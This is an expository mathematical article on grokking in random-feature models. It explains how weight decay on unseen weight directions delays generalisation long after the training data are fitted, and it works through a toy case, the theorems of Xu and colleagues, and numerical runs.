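# Provable grokking in random-feature models: how gradient descent with weight decay moves from memorisation to generalisation

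## Grokking, random-feature models and weight decay

In grokking, a model gets every training example right but keeps predicting badly on new examples for thousands or hundreds of thousands of further training steps before becoming accurate on them. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) saw this effect in small neural networks learning arithmetic tables and named it in *Grokking*.

### The 2022 experiments

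Each task was to fill in the missing entries in a table for an operation on two symbols, a ∘ b = c. In the best-known run the operation was division modulo 97, which uses only the numbers 0 to 96 and wraps round to zero after 96. The network was a small transformer, the architecture behind large language models, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters. It trained on half of the table's 9,312 entries and had to fill in the rest. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4.

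Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half of the table barely changed before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. Loss on the held-out half rose between roughly step 100 and step 100,000, then fell.

Power and colleagues also varied the amount of data and the training method. When 25 to 30 per cent of the entries in a table for combining permutations of five objects were available for training, removing one more per cent raised the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent, while the time to fit the training entries stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Of the methods they compared, weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step, helped most, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives.

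However, the experimenters left weight decay out of the million-step run to show how late generalisation can begin. So weight decay cannot be the only cause of grokking in networks, and a theory based on weight decay does not cover this run, the most famous example. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) lists grokking without explicit weight decay among the things the mechanism leaves unexplained.

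The causes of grokking have been hard to identify from experiments alone. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97 and saw full training accuracy at step 1,000 and 99 per cent test accuracy at step 33,000. With the same settings and other random seeds, the delay ranged from 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and one run in five had still not generalised when it reached its limit of 400,000 steps. Nobody can tell from such a run whether it would eventually have generalised. They also found that an apparent 2.18-fold difference in delay between transformers and plain networks shrank to 1.11-fold once they corrected mismatched settings. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, point out that quite different mechanisms can produce similar training curves. These difficulties explain the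 interest in a model simple enough that one can calculate the delay and see what it depends on.

### A network with a frozen first layer

Take a two-layer network with m hidden units. It computes

N(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x),

where σ(z) = max(0, z) is the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Ordinary training adjusts both the inner weights w and the outer weights a. Suppose instead that someone draws the inner weights at random once and never touches them again. Then σ(wⱼ·x) is just a number that anyone can compute from the input before training starts. Call it the feature φⱼ(x), collect the m features into a vector φ(x), and write θ for the outer weights. What remains is

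f(x) = θ·φ(x).

This is a random-feature model. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) proposed combining random features with a fast linear method to speed up kernel machines, an older family of learning algorithms. The function f can be nonlinear in x, because the features can be, but it is linear in θ, the only part that training changes. Fitting it with a squared loss is therefore ordinary linear regression with φ(x) in place of x.

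Random-feature models cannot learn new features, whereas many accounts of grokking in neural networks attribute it mainly to feature learning. The models do correspond to real networks, but only in a limited regime. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) recall in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that when training changes the weights of a very large network only slightly, the network behaves almost linearly in those weights, and its random initialisation determines its features.

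### The losses and the gradient step

The notation follows *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026), which gives the first end-to-end proof of grokking in this kind of model. There are n training examples x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ. The model is over-parameterised when m > n. A target is realisable when some weight vector θ* reproduces the true function exactly, f*(x) = θ*·φ(x), and the labels are noise-free, so yᵢ = θ*·φ(xᵢ).

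The training loss is half the average squared error on the training examples:

Lₙ(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (θ·φ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

The population loss is the average squared error over all inputs the model might meet, without the half:

L(θ) = E[(θ·φ(x) − f*(x))²].

The factor of one half in the training loss serves only to simplify the derivative, but it means that a model that errs equally on training and new inputs has a training loss half as large as its population loss.

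Gradient descent does not minimise Lₙ alone. It minimises Lₙ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector and λ is the weight decay. Statisticians call the added term a ridge penalty and the whole procedure ridge regression. With learning rate η, one step is

θ ← θ − (η/n) Σᵢ (θ·φ(xᵢ) − yᵢ) φ(xᵢ) − ηλθ.

The middle term corrects the errors on the training examples. The last term shrinks every weight by the fraction ηλ, regardless of the data. Penalising long weight vectors is therefore the same as decaying the weights under plain gradient descent, but the two differ when momentum is used. Training begins at a random θ₀ whose entries are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance ν², the initialisation scale.

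### Directions the data can and cannot reach

Put the feature vectors of the training examples into a table Φ, one row per example, so that Φ has n rows and m columns. Two m-by-m matrices carry most of the story. The sample covariance G = ΦᵀΦ/n describes the training set, and the population covariance Σ, the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over all inputs, describes everything. (Neither subtracts the mean, so "covariance" is a slight abuse.) For a realisable target both losses depend only on the error θ − θ*:

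Lₙ(θ) = ½(θ − θ*)ᵀG(θ − θ*) and L(θ) = (θ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ − θ*).

A matrix like G has m perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that G only scales. If u is an eigenvector of length one, then Gu = hu, where h ≥ 0 is its eigenvalue. Here h is the average squared change in the training predictions when the weights move one unit along u. When h is large, the training loss is steep along u, so gradient descent fits that direction quickly.

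How quick? The penalised loss has a single minimum, the ridge solution, and gradient descent with a small enough learning rate converges to it. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the ridge solution by

1 − η(h + λ).

Each direction evolves at its own rate, independently of the others. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, derived the corresponding result without weight decay and pointed out that when h = 0, the factor is exactly 1, so the weights in those directions never change from their initial values. They called these directions a frozen subspace.

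Over-parameterisation guarantees that such directions exist. Φ has only n rows, so at least m − n of the m eigenvalues are zero. With 100 examples and 1,000 features, that is at least 900. The directions with h > 0 span the row space of Φ, and we call them the fitted directions. The rest span its null space, and we call them the unseen directions. Moving θ along an unseen direction leaves every training prediction unchanged but may change the prediction for a new input, which is why Σ matters. Only weight decay acts on the unseen part of the weights, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step.

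### One training example, two features

The smallest case that groks has one training example (n = 1) and two features (m = 2). Suppose each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the true weights are θ* = (1, 1). The training example has φ(x₁) = (1, 1), so its label is 2.

Any weights with θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 fit it exactly. These weights form a line, and every point on it, such as (4, −2), (2, 0) or (1, 1), is an interpolator, meaning a weight vector with zero training error. The shortest of them, (1, 1), is the minimum-norm interpolator. The ridge solution is slightly closer to the origin and tends to (1, 1) as λ goes to zero.

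G has eigenvalue 2 along (1, 1), the fitted direction, and eigenvalue 0 along (1, −1), the unseen direction. With the weights written as θ = s(1, 1) + d(1, −1), the training prediction is 2s and doesn't depend on d. For a new input with features (1, −1), the prediction is 2d and the correct answer is 0.

If gradient descent starts at θ = (5, −1), then s = 2 and d = 3 initially. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, each step multiplies the error in s by about 0.8 and multiplies d by 0.9999.

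| Step | Weights | Training loss | Population loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5.00, −1.00) | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| 12 | (4.06, −1.93) | 0.009 | 18.0 |
| 1,000 | (3.71, −1.71) | below 0.000001 | 14.7 |
| 10,000 | (2.10, −0.10) | below 0.000001 | 2.4 |
| 37,500 | (1.07, 0.93) | below 0.000001 | just under 0.01 |

The training loss falls below 0.01 within 12 steps, while the population loss takes about 37,500. In between, the weights move along the line of interpolators from near (4, −2) toward (1, 1), and this movement is not visible in the training predictions. Halving λ would double the number of steps the population loss takes without changing the number for the training loss.

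Kim warns that three weight vectors are easy to confuse: the interpolator that the fast phase reaches, the minimum-norm interpolator, and the weights that predict best on the whole population. The last two coincide in this example only because θ* = (1, 1).

The population loss in the table falls smoothly, whereas the 2022 curves stay flat for a long time and then jump. Xu and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the measure, since accuracy counts each answer as either right or wrong. When they scored their own regression model in a similar way, by the share of inputs with squared error below a threshold, the plateau appeared. The toy case behaves the same way. With a threshold of 0.01, exactly half of all inputs count as correct from step 14 until about step 40,900, and then all of them do.

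### What a complete proof has to show

To state this picture as a theorem, we fix two thresholds, ε and c ≥ ε. A loss below ε counts as good, and a loss above c counts as bad. The memorisation time t₁ is the last step at which the training loss is at least ε. The generalisation time t₂ is the first step at which the population loss is at most c. The delay is t₂ − t₁. In the toy case, with both thresholds at 0.01, t₁ is 11 and t₂ is about 37,500. A full proof has three parts.

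1. The model fits early. This takes an upper bound on t₁.
2. Bad prediction persists well past the fitting. This takes a lower bound on t₂ that clearly exceeds the bound on t₁. Showing that the model predicts badly at the moment of fitting is too weak, because it might recover one step later.
3. The model predicts well in the end: the population loss falls below ε and stays there.

The words "stays there" matter. If the true weights are (2, 0) but the training example and starting point are the same, the label is still 2, so training follows exactly the same path. Around step 11,000 the weights pass almost through (2, 0), and the population loss drops nearly to zero. Weight decay then moves them to (1, 1), where the loss is 2. By the definition above, t₂ exists even though the final model is poor.

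Something like this third failure occurs in less artificial settings, so fixed features and a realisable target are evidently not enough for grokking. In *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) trained a linear model on fixed, non-random sine and cosine features that could exactly express the target, subtraction modulo 97. As they added more features at constant weight decay, the best held-out accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.07. Accuracy did not recover late in training because the ridge solution itself was wrong.

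Earlier theory tended to prove only one or two parts of grokking. According to Xu and colleagues, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved that training has a fast phase of fitting and a slow phase of shrinking weights, but not that predictions are bad at the end of the first phase or good at the end of the second. A 2024 paper by a different Xu, with Wang, Frei, Vardi and Hu, came closest. It proved that a network trained on a particular classification problem overfits after one step, with chance-level test accuracy, and eventually classifies perfectly. It did not determine whether accuracy starts improving at the second step.

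### Why a start from zero shows no delay

This kind of grokking cannot happen when gradient descent starts from θ = 0, as it usually does in textbook treatments of linear regression. Each gradient step adds a sum of multiples of the training feature vectors φ(xᵢ), which lies in the row space of Φ, and weight decay only rescales the weights. Weights that start at zero therefore never acquire an unseen part for weight decay to remove later. In the toy case, starting at (0, 0) gives t₁ = 11 and t₂ = 12.

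Hastie and colleagues include the standard proof that gradient descent from zero, without weight decay, converges to the minimum-norm interpolator. A randomly initialised model with a very small λ approaches the same point after a long delay, which can be seen as the time weight decay needs to remove the effect of the initial weights. Without weight decay, that effect persists, which is why Advani and Saxe found that heavily over-parameterised models need small initial weights to predict well.

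*Minnorm training* (2018) supports this reading. It tests deep linear networks with a training algorithm that decays the weights in the frozen subspace. The final test error was the same whatever the initial scale, and it eventually matched that of a linear model from which the experimenters had removed the frozen weights by hand.

Starting the weights at zero easily removes the delay when only the outer weights train. It does not work for the full two-layer network above, because the gradient is also zero when both layers are zero, so training never begins. A zero start also does not prevent every delay in generalisation. A fitted direction with a tiny eigenvalue still takes long to learn, and Gning and Dohmatob prove a delay without any weight decay in a model that is not linear in its weights. The delay that weight decay governs does require a random start. If the n training feature vectors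 are linearly independent, the unseen part of θ₀ has expected squared length (m − n)ν², and every training step multiplies that squared length by (1 − ηλ)².

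## The simplest case: a target that is zero everywhere

Suppose the true function is f*(x) = 0 for every input. Every label is then zero, θ* = 0, and a model with zero weights would be correct without any training. A model with random initial weights produces random outputs, which training has to remove. Xu and colleagues use this case as a warm-up, and their Theorem 4.1 covers all three parts of a grokking proof using little more than linear algebra.

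This case is easy because weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, where the model matches the target exactly. The ridge solution is exactly 0 for every positive λ, so proving that the model eventually predicts well takes almost no work. But the case is of limited use for understanding learning, because decay alone would bring the model to the zero function with a single training example or none. The training examples only determine which of its outputs vanish early. With a nonzero target, the model needs information from the data, and the proof needs an extra argument.

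### One matrix, applied at every step

With zero labels, the gradient step becomes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηGθₜ − ηλθₜ = (I − η(G + λI))θₜ,

where I is the identity matrix and θₜ stands for the weights after t steps. Training therefore multiplies the starting weights by the same matrix t times:

θₜ = (I − η(G + λI))ᵗ θ₀.

Now write θ = θ∥ + θ⊥, where θ∥ lies in the fitted directions and θ⊥ in the unseen ones. The matrix G keeps the fitted part in the row space and maps the unseen part to zero, so the two parts never mix:

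- fitted part: θ∥ ← (I − η(G + λI))θ∥
- unseen part: θ⊥ ← (1 − ηλ)θ⊥

Let h_min be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of G. With a small learning rate, every fitted component shrinks by at least the fraction η(h_min + λ) per step, while every unseen component shrinks by exactly ηλ. The ratio of these two rates is (h_min + λ)/λ. If λ is a thousandth of h_min, for example, even the slowest fitted direction decays about 1,001 times as fast as the unseen ones. (Kim derives the same split for gradient descent with momentum, which changes both rates.)

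If u₁, …, uₘ are the eigenvectors of G, with eigenvalues h₁, …, hₘ, the training loss is

Lₙ(θₜ) = ½ Σⱼ hⱼ (1 − η(hⱼ + λ))²ᵗ (uⱼ·θ₀)²,

and the population loss is L(θₜ) = θₜᵀΣθₜ.

### The three bounds

Let R be the average squared length of the training feature vectors, which is also the sum of the eigenvalues of G. Let s_min be the smallest eigenvalue of the population covariance Σ. Xu and colleagues assume η ≤ 2/(R + 2λ) and prove the following for every step t.

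1. Training loss: Lₙ(θₜ) ≤ (R/2) · (1 − ηh_min − ηλ)²ᵗ · ‖θ₀‖².
2. Population loss: with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−(m − n)/32), L(θₜ) ≥ s_min · (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ · (m − n)ν²/2.
3. Length of the weights: ‖θₜ‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ · ‖θ₀‖².

The first bound has the fast rate, and the other two have the slow one. Solving the first for the memorisation time gives

t₁ ≤ ln(R‖θ₀‖²/2ε) / (2η(h_min + λ)),

and solving the second for the generalisation time gives, when ηλ is small,

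t₂ ≥ ln(s_min(m − n)ν²/2c) / (2ηλ), approximately.

As λ goes to zero, the bound on t₂ grows without limit, while the bound on t₁ never exceeds its value at λ = 0. Xu and colleagues therefore name three conditions for grokking: m much larger than n, λ much smaller than h_min, and λ tending to zero. The logarithm in the second formula adds a fourth condition, that s_min(m − n)ν²/2 must exceed c. If the initial weights are so small that the model predicts well from the beginning, generalisation is not delayed.

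### Proving the training bound

The largest eigenvalue of G, h_max, is at most R, because R is the sum of all the eigenvalues and none of them is negative. Hence

Lₙ(θ) = ½ θ∥ᵀGθ∥ ≤ (h_max/2)‖θ∥‖² ≤ (R/2)‖θ∥‖².

It remains to show that the squared length of θ∥ shrinks at least by the factor (1 − ηh_min − ηλ)² per step. This is immediate for a very small learning rate, because the factor 1 − η(h + λ) is then positive and decreases as h grows. With a larger learning rate, η(h_max + λ) could be close to 2, which would make the factor for the steepest direction close to −1. The weights would then jump back and forth across zero along that direction and barely get smaller, so a fitted direction could shrink more slowly than the unseen ones.

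The published proof rules this out by requiring η < 1/(λ + h_max), which the theorem's assumption does not always imply. That assumption is still sufficient, because for an eigenvalue h above h_min, its squared factor is at most that of h_min exactly when η(h + h_min + 2λ) ≤ 2. Two different nonzero eigenvalues add up to at most R, so η ≤ 2/(R + 2λ) guarantees this condition. If all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, their factors are equal too, so the condition is not needed.

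The last step replaces the initial value of ‖θ∥‖² with the larger ‖θ₀‖². This makes the bound loose when m is much larger than n, because most of the length of θ₀ lies in the unseen directions. The looseness only affects the constant in front, so it enters t₁ through a logarithm.

### Proving that bad predictions persist

For the second bound, we discard everything except the unseen part. Since Σ stretches no direction by less than s_min,

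L(θₜ) = θₜᵀΣθₜ ≥ s_min‖θₜ‖² ≥ s_min‖θ⊥,ₜ‖² = s_min(1 − ηλ)²ᵗ‖θ⊥,₀‖².

The only random quantity left is ‖θ⊥,₀‖², the squared length of the unseen part of the starting weights. The unseen directions form a space of dimension k ≥ m − n. Let e₁, …, eₖ be perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The starting weights are independent normal variables with variance ν², drawn independently of the training inputs. The k numbers θ₀·eⱼ are therefore also independent normal variables with variance ν², whichever directions are unseen. Their squares add up to ‖θ⊥,₀‖², so ‖θ⊥,₀‖²/ν² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, which has mean k.

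When k is large, such a sum rarely strays far from its mean. Xu and colleagues use the inequality that the relative deviation reaches a value a between 0 and 1 with probability at most 2exp(−ka²/8). Setting a = ½ gives

‖θ⊥,₀‖² ≥ kν²/2 with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−k/32).

Replacing k by the smaller number m − n gives the bound in the theorem. The probability is over the draw of the starting weights only. For a good draw, the lower bound holds at every later step, because θ⊥ at step t is a fixed multiple of θ⊥ at step 0. The proof therefore rules out a recovery immediately after fitting, a possibility that the 2024 result on two-layer networks left open.

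The constant 32 can be improved. The inequality above limits deviations in both directions, but the proof only has to exclude a sum that is too small. A one-sided inequality due to Laurent and Massart, reproduced in *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (2012), lowers the bound on the failure probability to exp(−k/16). For 99 per cent confidence, this reduces the required surplus of features over examples from 170 to 74. With a surplus of fewer than 23, the original bound on the failure probability exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee for the earlier example with two features and one training example, even though that example groks.

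Replacing Σ with its smallest eigenvalue can weaken the bound much more. If one combination of features is zero for every input, then s_min = 0 and the second bound reduces to L ≥ 0. The bound is tightest when Σ is a multiple of the identity, meaning that an error of a given size increases the loss by the same amount in every direction. Such features are called isotropic.

### Proving that the weights shrink to zero

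For the third bound, the eigenvectors again do most of the work. The squared length of θₜ is the sum of (1 − η(hⱼ + λ))²ᵗ(uⱼ·θ₀)² over all m directions. Each factor 1 − η(hⱼ + λ) is at most 1 − ηλ, because hⱼ is never negative. It is at least −(1 − ηλ) whenever η(hⱼ + 2λ) ≤ 2, and the condition on the learning rate ensures this because hⱼ ≤ R. So no component shrinks more slowly than the unseen ones. (Xu and colleagues reach the same result without eigenvectors, by expanding the squared length after one step.)

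If s_max is the largest eigenvalue of Σ, then L(θₜ) ≤ s_max‖θₜ‖², so the population loss converges to zero. The lower and upper bounds on the loss both contain the factor (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ, so no better proof could improve on this slow rate. For isotropic features, the two bounds typically differ by a factor of about two when m is much larger than n.

### Why the textbook rate is too weak

The fitted part is treated separately here even though ridge regression has a standard convergence theorem. That theorem assumes strong convexity, which for a quadratic loss means that the curvature in every direction is at least some positive number μ. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) states that adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² to a convex loss makes it strongly convex with μ at least λ, and that gradient descent then multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most 1 − ημ at each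 step. Here μ is the smallest eigenvalue of G + λI, which is exactly λ whenever m > n, so the theorem's bound is 1 − ηλ per step.

Xu and colleagues point out that this argument gives

Lₙ(θₜ) ≤ R(1 − ηλ)²ᵗ‖θ₀‖².

This inequality is true but doesn't help prove grokking, because its upper bound on the training loss decays at the same slow rate as the lower bound on the population loss. The two losses could therefore fall together.

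The textbook rate is correct for the penalised loss, because that loss includes the term (λ/2)‖θ⊥‖², which decays slowly. No theorem about the whole penalised loss can therefore give a faster rate, so the proof has to separate the training loss from the penalty. Within the row space, the smallest eigenvalue of G + λI is h_min + λ, and applying the standard argument there alone gives the fast rate.

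There is also a general theorem for the case without weight decay. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026), in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, recall that they began by looking for the simplest proof that gradient descent converges at a geometric rate on least squares, where strong convexity can fail with as few as two features. They settled on a condition from the 1960s, which requires that

½‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ μ(f(θ) − f_min)

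for some positive μ, where ∇f is the gradient of the loss f and f_min is its lowest value. The loss can then be flat along a whole line of solutions, provided that it is steep enough everywhere else. Least squares always satisfies the condition, and the *Handbook* identifies the constant as the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, which is h_min for our training loss. At λ = 0 this gives fast fitting straight away. With λ > 0, gradient descent minimises the penalised loss instead, the constant becomes λ, and the difficulty returns.

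### A run with 100 examples and 10,000 features

To illustrate grokking, Xu and colleagues plot 50 independent runs on the zero target with n = 100, m = 10,000, λ = 0.00001, η = 1 and ν² = 1. In their ridge experiments, the features are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1/m. The features are therefore isotropic, with Σ = I/m, and the population loss is ‖θ‖²/m.

The fast rate depends on the nonzero eigenvalues of G. Advani and Saxe use the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of large random matrices, for features scaled in the same way. After division by n to match the definition of G, the law puts the nonzero eigenvalues between

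(1 − √(n/m))²/n = 0.0081 and (1 + √(n/m))²/n = 0.0121.

The law is exact only in the limit of infinite size. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) gives a bound for finite matrices with normal entries. Here, the bound implies that h_min is above 0.0072, except with probability below 1 in 100,000. The slowest fitted direction then decays at least 700 times as fast as the unseen directions.

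Averaging the exact expressions for the two losses over the random start, with the Marchenko–Pastur law for the eigenvalues, gives these values:

| Step | Training loss | Population loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.067 | 0.989 |
| 200 | 0.0093 | 0.986 |
| 500 | 0.00003 | 0.980 |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.970 |
| 10,000 | below 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.811 |
| 100,000 | below 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.134 |
| 230,000 | below 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.00995 |

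With both thresholds at 0.01, t₁ is about 196 and t₂ is about 229,800, more than a thousand times as long. This is because the 100 fitted directions account for, on average, only 1 per cent of the squared length of the starting weights θ₀, and the 9,900 unseen directions account for the rest. Fitting the data perfectly therefore removes only 1 per cent of the population loss.

Individual runs differ little from these averages. The initial population loss varies by about 1.4 per cent between runs, which shifts t₂ by roughly 700 steps. The initial training loss varies by about 14 per cent because it depends on only 100 random numbers, but this shifts t₁ by about seven steps.

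With h_min = 0.0081 and ‖θ₀‖² = 10,000, the theorem's first bound guarantees a training loss below 0.01 after 806 steps, about four times the actual number. The second guarantees that the population loss stays above 0.01 until about step 195,000, except with a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁴. The third guarantees that the population loss is below 0.01 by about step 230,300. The theorem therefore proves a delay of at least 194,000 steps, while the actual delay is nearly 230,000.

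The textbook bound guarantees a training loss below 0.01 only after about 691,000 steps, three times as long as the model takes to generalise. The penalised loss actually falls below 0.01 after about 80,000 steps, and almost all of that time goes into reducing the penalty from the unseen weights.

### No weight decay, and a lot of it

At λ = 0 the unseen part does not change while the fitted part still goes to zero, so the weights converge to θ⊥,₀. In the run above, the training loss would fall almost exactly as before, but the population loss would drop from 1.00 to 0.99 and stay there however long training continued. This agrees with Advani and Saxe, who find that without weight decay or label noise, the late error is (1 − n/m) times the sum of the variances of the initial and true weights, which is 0.99 × (1 + 0) = 0.99 here.

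The final population loss therefore jumps at λ = 0. It stays at 0.99 when λ = 0, but any positive λ, however small, eventually brings it to zero. A run of limited length cannot show this jump. With λ = 10⁻⁸, for example, the population loss would still be 0.988 after 100,000 steps.

At the other extreme, the delay disappears. Keeping the other settings of the run fixed and changing only λ gives:

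| Weight decay λ | Memorisation time t₁ | Generalisation time t₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 196 | never |
| 0.00001 | 196 | 229,800 |
| 0.001 | 178 | 2,300 |
| 0.01 | 96 | 229 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 22 |

When λ = 0.01, λ is about as large as the nonzero eigenvalues of G. A fitted direction loses about 2 per cent of its remaining length per step and an unseen one loses 1 per cent, so the two losses fall at similar speeds and the delay is 133 steps. At λ = 0.1, weight decay dominates in every direction and the delay is six steps, about three of which come from the factor of one half in the definition of the training loss.

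This heavier weight decay does no harm when the target is zero, because the ridge solution is zero for every positive λ. With a nonzero target, the same penalty also pulls the fitted weights away from the values that reproduce the labels.

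## Any target the features can express

When the target is not zero, gradient descent with weight decay converges to the ridge solution θ_λ rather than the true weights θ*. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue h, the component of θ_λ is h/(h + λ) times that of θ*. Along the fitted directions, θ_λ therefore falls slightly short of θ*, and the training loss never quite reaches zero. Along the unseen directions, where h = 0, θ_λ has no component, even if θ* has a large one. The final model can predict well only if the missing part of θ* hardly affects the predictions for new inputs.

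Xu and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that a delay occurs despite both complications. The theorem covers every realisable target and any fixed feature map that meets its conditions. In a random-feature model, the features actually drawn must meet those conditions.

### The theorem

Choose a threshold ε for the training loss, a threshold c ≥ ε for the population loss and a small failure probability δ. Suppose that no feature vector is longer than b, so ‖φ(x)‖ ≤ b for every input x, and that the starting weights are independent normal variables with variance ν². The theorem has four further conditions, in which "of order" hides a numerical constant:

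- Training examples: n is at least of order (b⁴‖θ*‖⁴/ε²) · ln(1/δ).
- Surplus features: m − n is at least of order ln(1/δ), ‖θ*‖²/ν² or c/(s_min ν²), whichever is largest.
- Weight decay: λ is at most of order ε/‖θ*‖² or b√ε/‖θ*‖, whichever is smaller.
- Learning rate: η < 1/(λ + b²).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training examples and the starting weights,

t₁ ≤ ln(6b²‖θ₀‖²/ε) / (2ηh_min)

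and

t₂ ≥ ln( (m − n)ν² / (2(√(c/s_min) + ‖θ*‖)²) ) / (4ηλ),

and the population loss is at most ε at every sufficiently late step. Here h_min is again the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the sample covariance G, and s_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the population covariance Σ. Letting λ go to zero again makes the guaranteed delay arbitrarily long.

The four conditions guarantee a delay only if λ is also well below h_min, as with the zero target. None of them relates λ to h_min, so if two training examples have nearly identical features, for instance, h_min can be far smaller than λ. The upper bound on t₁ may then exceed the lower bound on t₂.

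The paper states the condition on the number of features in two ways. The main text has the term c/(s_min ν²), as above, while the restatement of the theorem in the appendix has c²/(s_min² ν²). The main text is right, because the proof only requires m − n ≥ 8c/(s_min ν²). A change of units leads to the same conclusion. Multiplying all the labels and starting weights by 10, and the thresholds c and ε by 100, changes only the scale of training, so the conditions should not change. The ratio c/(s_min ν²) stays the same, but c²/(s_min² ν²) becomes 100 times as large.

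Adding features is not always enough to meet this condition. The m eigenvalues of Σ sum to the average squared length of a feature vector, which is at most b², so s_min is at most b²/m, a bound that shrinks as m grows. Substituting this bound into m − n ≥ 8c/(s_min ν²) shows that b²ν² must exceed 8c, however many features there are. The starting weights must be large enough that the untrained model's average squared output exceeds 8c.

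### The training loss falls quickly

Theorem 4.4 gives the bound on the memorisation time. Let zₜ = θₜ − θ_λ be the remaining difference from the ridge solution. One training step gives

zₜ₊₁ = (I − η(G + λI))zₜ,

which is the recursion that θₜ follows for the zero target. The two rates therefore carry over, and we write ρ = 1 − η(h_min + λ) for the slowest factor in the fitted directions. The condition on η keeps every factor positive, because the largest eigenvalue of G is at most b².

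Measuring from θ_λ has a cost, since the training loss is not at its lowest there. Its gradient at θ_λ is −λθ_λ, which exactly balances the pull of weight decay. Expanding the training loss around θ_λ therefore leaves two terms that were absent for the zero target:

Lₙ(θₜ) = ½zₜᵀGzₜ − λzₜ·θ_λ + Lₙ(θ_λ).

Because θ_λ lies in the row space, the middle term involves only the fitted part of zₜ, so it also decays at the fast rate.

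To bound the size of these terms, Xu and colleagues compare θ_λ with θ*. The ridge solution minimises the penalised loss, and θ* has zero training loss, so

Lₙ(θ_λ) + (λ/2)‖θ_λ‖² ≤ (λ/2)‖θ*‖².

The ridge solution therefore has norm at most that of the true weights, ‖θ_λ‖ ≤ ‖θ*‖, and training loss at most (λ/2)‖θ*‖². The proof of generalisation uses both facts again.

The squared length of θ₀ is close to mν². If m is at least of order ‖θ*‖²/ν², the starting weights are thus very likely to be longer than θ*, which gives ‖z₀‖ ≤ ‖θ₀‖ + ‖θ_λ‖ ≤ 2‖θ₀‖. Putting everything together,

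Lₙ(θₜ) ≤ 2Rρ²ᵗ‖θ₀‖² + 2λρᵗ‖θ₀‖‖θ*‖ + (λ/2)‖θ*‖²,

where R is the average squared length of the training feature vectors. The proof makes each of the three terms at most ε/3. For the last term, this takes λ ≤ 2ε/(3‖θ*‖²). For the one with R, it takes ln(6R‖θ₀‖²/ε)/(2η(h_min + λ)) steps, up to a small correction that makes the true number slightly lower. The middle term is then small enough if λ ≤ √(Rε)/(√6‖θ*‖). Theorem 4.2 replaces R with its upper limit b² and drops λ from the denominator, which makes the bound on t₁ simpler and slightly weaker. This also explains a second difference between the main text and the appendix, which have b√ε and √(Rε) respectively in the condition on λ. The version with b is sufficient when the logarithm contains b² as well.

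A slightly different argument makes the condition from the middle term unnecessary. The square root of the training loss obeys the triangle inequality, so

√(2Lₙ(θₜ)) ≤ √R · ρᵗ‖z₀‖ + √(2Lₙ(θ_λ)).

Requiring each term on the right to be at most √(ε/2) leaves only the condition λ ≤ ε/(2‖θ*‖²), but changes the 6 inside the logarithm to an 8. Even without this change, the extra condition is the stricter of the two only when b²‖θ*‖² is below about 2.7ε, so that the target is close to zero for every input.

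The remaining condition on λ is also stricter than necessary. The formula for the components of θ_λ implies that the ridge solution's training loss is at most λ²‖θ*‖²/(2h_min), which is much smaller than the cruder bound (λ/2)‖θ*‖² when λ is well below h_min. In the earlier example with one training example and two features, the cruder bound is 0.001 and the actual loss is 0.0000005.

### Unseen starting weights keep the predictions bad

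Theorem 4.5 gives the lower bound on t₂. The unseen part of the weights decays exactly as it does for the zero target. What changes is the point from which the error is measured. The population loss now depends on the distance to θ* rather than to the origin, and

L(θₜ) ≥ s_min‖θₜ − θ*‖² ≥ s_min((1 − ηλ)ᵗ‖θ⊥,₀‖ − ‖θ*‖)²

as long as the expression in the outer brackets is positive. The chi-squared argument from the zero-target case shows that ‖θ⊥,₀‖² is at least (m − n)ν²/2, except with probability 2exp(−(m − n)/32). The population loss therefore stays at or above c for as long as

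(1 − ηλ)ᵗ √((m − n)ν²/2) ≥ √(c/s_min) + ‖θ*‖.

This holds at the start if each term on the right is at most half of √((m − n)ν²/2), which gives the requirements m − n ≥ 8‖θ*‖²/ν² and m − n ≥ 8c/(s_min ν²). The third requirement, m − n ≥ 32 ln(2/δ), limits the failure probability to δ.

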